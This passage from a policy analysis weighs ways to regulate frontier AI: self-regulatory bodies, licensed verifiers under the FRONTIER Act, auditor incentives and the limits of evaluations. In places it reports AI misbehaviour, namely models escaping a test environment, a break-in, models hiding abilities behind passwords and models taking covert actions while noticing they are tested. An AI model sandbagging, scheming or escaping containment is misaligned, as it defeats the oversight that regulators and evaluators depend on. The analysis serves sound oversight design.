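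The speed advantage is smaller than it looks if the body needs a government agency to approve its rules, as FINRA does. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, and a body that revised its tests every quarter would be due to make two more revisions in that time. The body could get approval for a general rule and change the details freely, but that would leave the supervising agency with little control over the tests a model had to pass.

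Funding would also be less secure than in finance. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, few of which could damage it by objecting to a fee. An AI body might depend on half a dozen companies, so it would be serious if one threatened to withhold its money or its models. Compulsory fees would remove most of that danger, but they aren't possible in a voluntary first stage like the one Hassabis proposes.

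Amodei prefers a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei's agency could block releases from the start, while Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary review.

### Five unresolved questions

The most careful critique of the idea comes from three people who think it could work: Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency; Elham Tabassi, who advised the US standards agency, NIST, on AI; and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. They set out five unresolved questions in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

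The first concern is independence, because the companies would be paying their own examiner. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a public majority on the board is enough protection, since the public members may develop conflicts of interest over time.

Unlike FINRA, an industry-funded AI licensing body would have to deal with national security. Its tests of whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid would produce findings that a government might want to classify. Its early access to every leading company's models would also make it an obvious target for spies. It would need enough contact with the intelligence services to know which threats to test for, but too much secrecy would turn it into an arm of those services.

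Legitimacy matters because Hassabis hopes that the American body will lead to international standards. Governments in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to defer to an organisation financed by American companies, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Access and talent are more immediate worries. Developers now decide, release by release, whether outside evaluators can see a model, and most of the people qualified to examine one work for the companies. There is also no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate for one version may mean little after an update.

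Their main remedy is to divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs common benchmarks. Separate institutions with a record of public-interest work would then evaluate the models. One suggested pairing is RAND, which has experience of classified research, and a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

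This deals with the worst conflict, since a company could no longer influence the pass mark by paying the people who set it. It is less clear who would pay the evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit to several years of funding, tied to access to their models, including those used only internally, so that they can't quietly withdraw the money or the access. Some industry money would therefore probably still reach the evaluators. Three sets of institutions would also take longer to set up than one, and the authors name no source for the neutral money.

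They also recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and treating early test results as provisional. That would shift the scheme from Hassabis's pass-or-fail test towards a licence for the developer. This seems the better choice because companies update their models so often, though it would make it harder for the body to stop one bad release.

### Can a private body refuse a licence?

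American courts have long allowed private groups to help regulate an industry if a government agency keeps the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested how far this principle limits FINRA. A FINRA panel had ordered the expulsion of Alpine, a small Utah brokerage, and told it to stop certain practices. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of disobeying and began a faster procedure to expel it. Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm this way until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because Alpine might otherwise go out of business before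 the review. The court let the procedure continue and did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

The ruling was narrow and preliminary, but its reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. A frontier model can lose its lead within months, so a developer that won an appeal a year after a refusal would gain very little. A cautious legislator would require a government agency to confirm the standards body's recommended refusals before they took effect. This should be workable if refusals are rare, though the agency would need enough expertise of its own to judge the recommendations.

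FINRA's power over brokers rests on an act of Congress. An executive order alone could have set up a voluntary AI body, but it probably could not have required all models sold in the United States to pass that body's tests.

### Can rivals agree on safety limits?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Two companies that agreed to delay their next models would be limiting what their customers could buy, and good motives might not be a legal defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

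This worry reached court on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit looks hard to win on those facts, because several executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything, and courts generally protect companies that ask the government for regulation. But the plaintiffs' case would be stronger if the companies met and agreed on a schedule.

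Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, since companies can share these and still compete. It would be much less useful for a slowdown, because it covers only what the government will prosecute. Private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September, could still sue and collect three times their losses if they won.

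The White House accord doesn't solve this problem either. In a 1940 case, the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had propped up petrol prices had no immunity, despite their argument that federal officials had known and approved. Regular meetings to set safety standards are probably lawful, but the president's signature wouldn't protect companies that agreed to delay products.

FINRA's members are better protected from antitrust suits because Congress gave the SEC authority over their conduct. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit against investment banks, partly because the SEC already supervised the practices in question. The slowdown that Hassabis mentions would be safest under a similar law, with a public agency ordering or approving it.

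### Why nuclear operators accept inspection by their peers

The American nuclear industry may be a better precedent than stockbroking, because its private inspector works to prevent accidents. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other operators visits each plant, watches people work and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5.

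INPO can't close a plant or fine its owner. Its reports are confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators put up with this because, after Three Mile Island, they believed another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry, so each had a strong interest in how the worst of them behaved. The law also gives them a financial reason, because if an accident exhausts one operator's insurance, all the others have to contribute more than $150 million for each reactor they own.

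Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO spent years urging the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism evidently carried more weight once the government had acted. Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

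AI developers share some of this exposure, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, whereas nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by teaching each other safer procedures. An inspector on loan from OpenAI would learn things at Anthropic that OpenAI would want to know. A body could avoid this by using only its own staff, but it would lose some of the expertise that makes the nuclear industry's approach attractive.

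Legislators could copy the nuclear industry's financial incentive by making frontier developers share the cost of any one developer's catastrophe. They would also need an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has always worked alongside an agency that could revoke its members' licences, and an AI standards body set up today would have no such agency behind it. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from banking in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

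## Could private verifiers licensed by the government check AI developers?

A government licence would give private inspectors of AI developers public authority. To get one, a firm would have to convince an agency that it was competent and independent, and the agency could later revoke the licence. Developers would have to submit to inspection by one of the licensed firms. The agency would still need experts, but fewer than if it tested every model itself.

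### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a system of licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing how they would meet it, and every company in the industry must buy supervision from a licensed regulator. One regulator might inspect software while another monitors cars on the road. Because companies prefer supervision that is cheap and unobtrusive, regulators have a reason to invent better methods. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

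The scheme depends on that last step, because companies also prefer lenient supervision. Car crashes are common enough that the government could use them to tell a good regulator from a bad one, but AI catastrophes would be much rarer. If five developers each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, the government would expect 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 catastrophes a year, or one every 20 years. It would have to judge AI regulators on their methods and on near misses instead.

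California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, tried to create such a market without compelling anyone to join. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers. In the bill's early form, a developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used a certificate as a defence. That would have given developers a reason to accept inspection, but it would have left victims to bear the losses when a certifier was careless. A certificate from the most lenient certifier would also have given the same protection as one from the strictest. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025, and in September California enacted SB 53, which has neither certifiers nor a liability shield.

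### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a compulsory version, the FRONTIER Act, in the House with two more members from each party. The bill came from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, its sponsors turned the draft's provisions on frontier models into a bill in only seven weeks.

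The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Gross revenue | No minimum | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
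| Main duties added | Report on each new model; report safety incidents | Safety framework, annual audit, registration | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The top tier would probably contain five or six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Commerce Department could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Ruling out a lower compute threshold is a strange choice, because algorithms are improving quickly and reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

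Developers in every tier would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Unlike California's definition of such an incident, the bill's definition includes any "loss of control" of a model, even if no one is hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase would plausibly cover the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containment after that incident.

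A large developer would have to write a safety framework, as the state laws already require, but the framework would also have to meet federal minimum requirements. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed it. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

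A company can pass this kind of audit by following a weak framework. The very large developers would therefore also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

### What the verifier would do

An applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan listing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and its plan was adequate.

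The verifier could then ask the developer for unredacted documents and access to staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally.

At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are good enough. If the verifier concludes that new evidence undermines an earlier favourable report, it must send a correction within a week.

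The bill calls the standard "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and defines it as a comparison of costs and benefits. The verifier has to consider both the size and the probability of each. In simplified form, a model meets the standard if

p(benefit) × benefit > p(catastrophe) × harm

Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of producing $100 billion in benefits, so its expected benefit is $90 billion. If it also had a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm would be $50 billion and the model would meet the standard. If that chance were 10 per cent, the expected harm would be $100 billion and the model would fail.

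Most people would consider a 5 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster far too high, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. The estimates of benefit and harm are also guesses, so a verifier who expects AI to cure cancer could approve almost anything, while one who takes extinction seriously could approve almost nothing. The bill leaves the methods to the verifiers' plans and to later regulations. A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would be easier to enforce, although the verifier would still have to estimate that probability.

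The July text has two other large gaps. It doesn't require a developer to wait for the verifier's opinion before releasing a model, and it doesn't itself oblige the developer to make the fixes the verifier recommends. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when those fixes are mandatory.

The scheme would also start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence, so they would never have to hire one if no verifier qualified. Even if the government granted a licence on the day it finished the rules, the duty might not take effect until about 18 months after the bill became law.

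*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises the more basic problem that the office might not have the money or specialists to tell good verifiers from ones that only seem good. The earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill includes neither provision and creates the Under Secretary's post only in a definition.

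### How the government could stop a dangerous model

Suppose a verifier is testing a model that a very large developer already uses internally. The verifier finds that the model can break into power stations' control systems without human help, and that the developer's safeguards don't prevent this. On March 1 the verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by March 4. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary can then issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too immediate.

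The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can stop or restrict development, release or internal use. For example, it might let the developer study the model on isolated computers and forbid everything else. By default, it also applies to modified versions of the model, so the developer couldn't escape it by retraining the model slightly.

A provisional order served on March 5 would expire after 45 days, on April 19. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding of the facts and reasons. A final order issued on April 19 would last 90 days, until July 18, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it.

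The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can also challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court there. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Over the full 135 days, one continuing violation could cost $1.35 billion, or 2.7 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Wilful violations are crimes, which would probably worry executives more.

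This procedure is reasonably quick once the verifier has reached a conclusion, but a verifier with worrying, ambiguous results could go on testing for weeks before the 72 hours begin. The Secretary may also decline to act on a referral, though state attorneys general who ask to receive referrals would at least know about it. The Secretary can issue an order against a developer in any tier, even without a referral.

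The word "imminent" may also limit the government's power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. On a plain reading, the risk must exist now but the disaster could be years away. A court might well read the power more narrowly.

### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

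The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. It was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The earlier draft had a similar but broader clause. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock had called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the clause made it harmful on balance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also objected to the July bill's restrictions on state laws and added that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

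On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would guarantee evaluators access to developers and have the government assign the evaluators. It would also leave stronger state laws in place and allow corrective orders, the lack of which was one of the main gaps in the July text.

On the same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

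The sponsors had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act ready by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it stronger than the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would help a victim like Hugging Face.

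The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and his co-authors think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost immediately.

Government evaluators avoid the conflict of interest that private ones have, but using them brings back the problem of hiring. A third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would combine the two approaches by having private verifiers assess models and requiring developers to get government approval before releasing one.

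None of these bills had become law by December 4, 2026, and all unfinished bills lapse in January. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined the revised version. That left the SAFE AI Act as the only newer bill with sponsors from both parties.

The White House has moved faster on outside checks. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors would have no federal licence. If each company chooses its own auditor, the arrangement will have the weakness that critics of private verification fear most.

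### The trouble with choosing your own examiner

A verifier that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act's ban on linking an auditor's fee to its findings doesn't remove this reason, because the developer can still hire a different auditor next year.

Fathom, a non-profit that also backed SB 813, argues that the July bill deals with the problem by licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails. The bill requires revocation if a model fails the standard after a verifier has approved it, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

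But the bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster, but this much would leave a careless verifier with almost nothing to lose except its licence.

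Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known failure of this arrangement. A bank that sold mortgage securities paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them, and it could ask several agencies for a preliminary view before choosing one. The SEC formally recognised the leading agencies, and many pension funds and other investors could buy only highly rated securities. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

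Some of this was honest error, because the agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country. But in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found signs that the agencies had also favoured their biggest customers. Among mortgage securities issued from 2004 to 2006, those from large issuers later lost more value than those with the same rating from small issuers. This is worrying for AI because every customer in the top tier would be a big one.

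*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' corporate bond ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Regulatory markets rely on competition to improve supervision, but here competition seems to have made it worse, probably because no one was measuring the agencies' accuracy and punishing the inaccurate ones.

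In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to rate new complex securities. The final law instead told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Better evidence on assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

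Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected 233 factories for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

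- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by chance or faulty instruments.

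Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Gujarat later made random assignment part of its regular audit system.

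This is strong evidence that how auditors get their work and pay can determine whether they tell the truth. It doesn't show that random assignment alone would have been enough, because the factories got all the changes together. If auditors had kept their low fees, or had known that no one would repeat their measurements, they might have kept inventing numbers even without pressure from the factories.

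Lawmakers who want the same result should therefore copy more than Gujarat's method of assigning auditors. The revised FRONTIER Act would have the government assign evaluators, but a developer that still negotiated the fee could underfund a strict one. A compulsory levy on developers, paid into a central fund, would prevent this. The July text already allows something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. Ordering some of these at random would be better, because a verifier could then never be sure its work would go unchecked.

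The factories probably cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them, and it tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violators. Honest reports about AI models would achieve little if the government couldn't act on them, so the corrective orders in Trahan's revision matter as much as the assignment of evaluators.

### A market with five clients

Gujarat had hundreds of factories, whereas the FRONTIER Act's top tier might have five companies. If developers chose their own verifiers and three verifiers shared the five companies equally, each would average 5/3 clients and would lose 60 per cent of its business if one left. Few firms could be strict under that pressure. In this respect, the case for not letting clients choose their verifiers is stronger for AI than it was for pollution.

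Random assignment would be harder to run, though. Each verifier would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same developer again, and a newly assigned verifier's staff might need months to learn how a company trains and tests its models. Assignments of perhaps three years, with no immediate repeat, seem a sensible compromise. The verifier's employees might also hope for jobs at the company they were examining, at several times the salary. Random assignment wouldn't remove that incentive, so the law would need to require a waiting period before they could move.

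A market this small also weakens the threat to revoke a licence. If there were only two or three verifiers, closing one would leave its clients unexamined or overload the others. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with the accounting firm KPMG for $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, probably in part because they feared leaving only three large accounting firms. The government might similarly hesitate to revoke a careless AI verifier's licence. Verifiers could survive more easily if they also sold annual audits to the larger group of companies in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. The government could also keep a small testing team to take over when a verifier failed.

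The repeat measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat audits to copy. An engineer there could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. But two honest verifiers could examine the same AI model and disagree about whether it was safe, and the government would have no accepted method for deciding which was right.

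## Can outside testers tell whether a frontier model is safe enough?

An evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, gives its clearest result when testers see the model do something dangerous. Two honest verifiers who have both seen this are most likely to agree. The UK government's AI Security Institute published a good example on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can measure hacking safely. The institute had hardened this one and had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run, doing original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

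The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show how they would perform against a company whose security staff were fighting back, or whether a customer could get past the safeguards in the public versions. But it leaves little doubt that the models have the ability, and the institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both. A regulator could reasonably forbid OpenAI from publishing the weights on this evidence alone. It would need separate evidence about the safeguards to decide whether customers should have access.

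Tests like this also quickly become obsolete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Eight months later the institute could no longer tell the best models apart using its hardest network.

### Why a clean result proves less

If a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the testers haven't found how to elicit that ability. OpenAI says a model's performance depends partly on the harness, the surrounding software that affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A tester with a poor harness will underestimate the model. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

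A model might also hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Further training on a few good examples without the password often restored the full ability. This is encouraging, but a model that hid an ability on its own might be harder to unlock. Testers also need permission to retrain the model, which developers don't always give.

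It is harder still to show that a model won't misbehave, because the question is how often. Suppose it misbehaves in a proportion p of its runs. The chance that a tester sees nothing wrong in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a tester with no failures has to allow for, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

A model that completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving could still misbehave in up to 0.3 per cent of cases. Lowering that limit to one in 50,000 would take 150,000 clean runs, slightly more than the 141,006 past runs that Anthropic searched for break-ins.

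The formula assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides direct evidence against this. The researchers measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user. Special training cut the rate in o3 from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Altering that reasoning to make a model less aware of the test led to more covert actions, and making it more aware led to fewer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

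Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this awareness as one reason why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer uses the model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face break-in did happen too early for a test of the final version to catch.

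### From ability to harm

A test can correctly measure what a model knows and still be a poor guide to the damage it would do. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues gave expert virologists difficult practical questions in their own specialities for the *Virology Capabilities Test*. The experts averaged 22 per cent with internet access, and o3 scored 44 per cent. A regulator could easily have concluded from these scores that such a model would help an amateur do laboratory work competently.

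Hong and colleagues tested that more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet only. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks similar to those involved in building a virus. The AI made no significant difference. About 5.2 per cent of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group.

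The trial is better evidence about harm than any written test, because the participants had to make the cells grow. But it doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished in either group that it could have detected only a large effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

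The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those on sale in December 2026. Anthropic's own laboratory studies had the same problem, and a regulator's would too. It seems best to run such trials continually, measure how far the quick tests overstate or understate the danger, and correct those tests accordingly.

### What an audit adds

Because so much depends on what the company does, several dozen researchers have proposed examining the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as one in which an outside party verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of data or weights,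 and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

The proposal grades audits by how much a reader can trust them, on four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company.
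- At AAL-3 the auditor takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted.
- At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything important.

Auditors get more access at higher levels. This can include the model's internal workings, the training process, governance records, staff interviews and the company's allocation of computing power, which might reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share at all, although the auditors would have to trust the summary.

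Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A regulator issuing a licence today would therefore have to take some of the developer's account on trust, however good the auditors were.

The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would gain work from compulsory audits, yet they openly acknowledge how little an audit can promise. A conclusion may become misleading within days because a company has changed the model or the software around it. The contributors want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine what changes slowly, such as management,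 carry out a fresh review after a release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

### Who would audit the auditors?

Someone would have to decide what counts as a competent audit and keep that decision up to date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards are worse than insufficient because they multiply, contradict each other, are ignored and quickly fall out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to interpret and generate images, so a standard written for the original product would not have covered the later one.

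A system can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which few people had expected of models that only produced text. A model that can write code may pose little biological risk until someone releases better software for designing organisms. Manheim and colleagues therefore want a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods. The board would require auditors to examine the whole development process and the company's safety culture, as aviation regulators do when they ask employees how important safety is to their work.

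Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar body with more power, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. An AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. It could also supervise the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

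The accounting board rechecks a sample of audits each year. In its 2023 inspections, about 46 per cent of the audits it examined had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the general rate. Still, these deficiencies occurred in a profession with detailed rules and more than a century of practice. An AI board could catch an auditor that skipped a step, but would find it much harder to identify one that followed every step and still misjudged the model.

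### The access outsiders have now

Anthropic has so far given outside evaluators more access than any other developer has. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

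*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on November 5, was an early test of the relationship. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, a far wider power than the one it had announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

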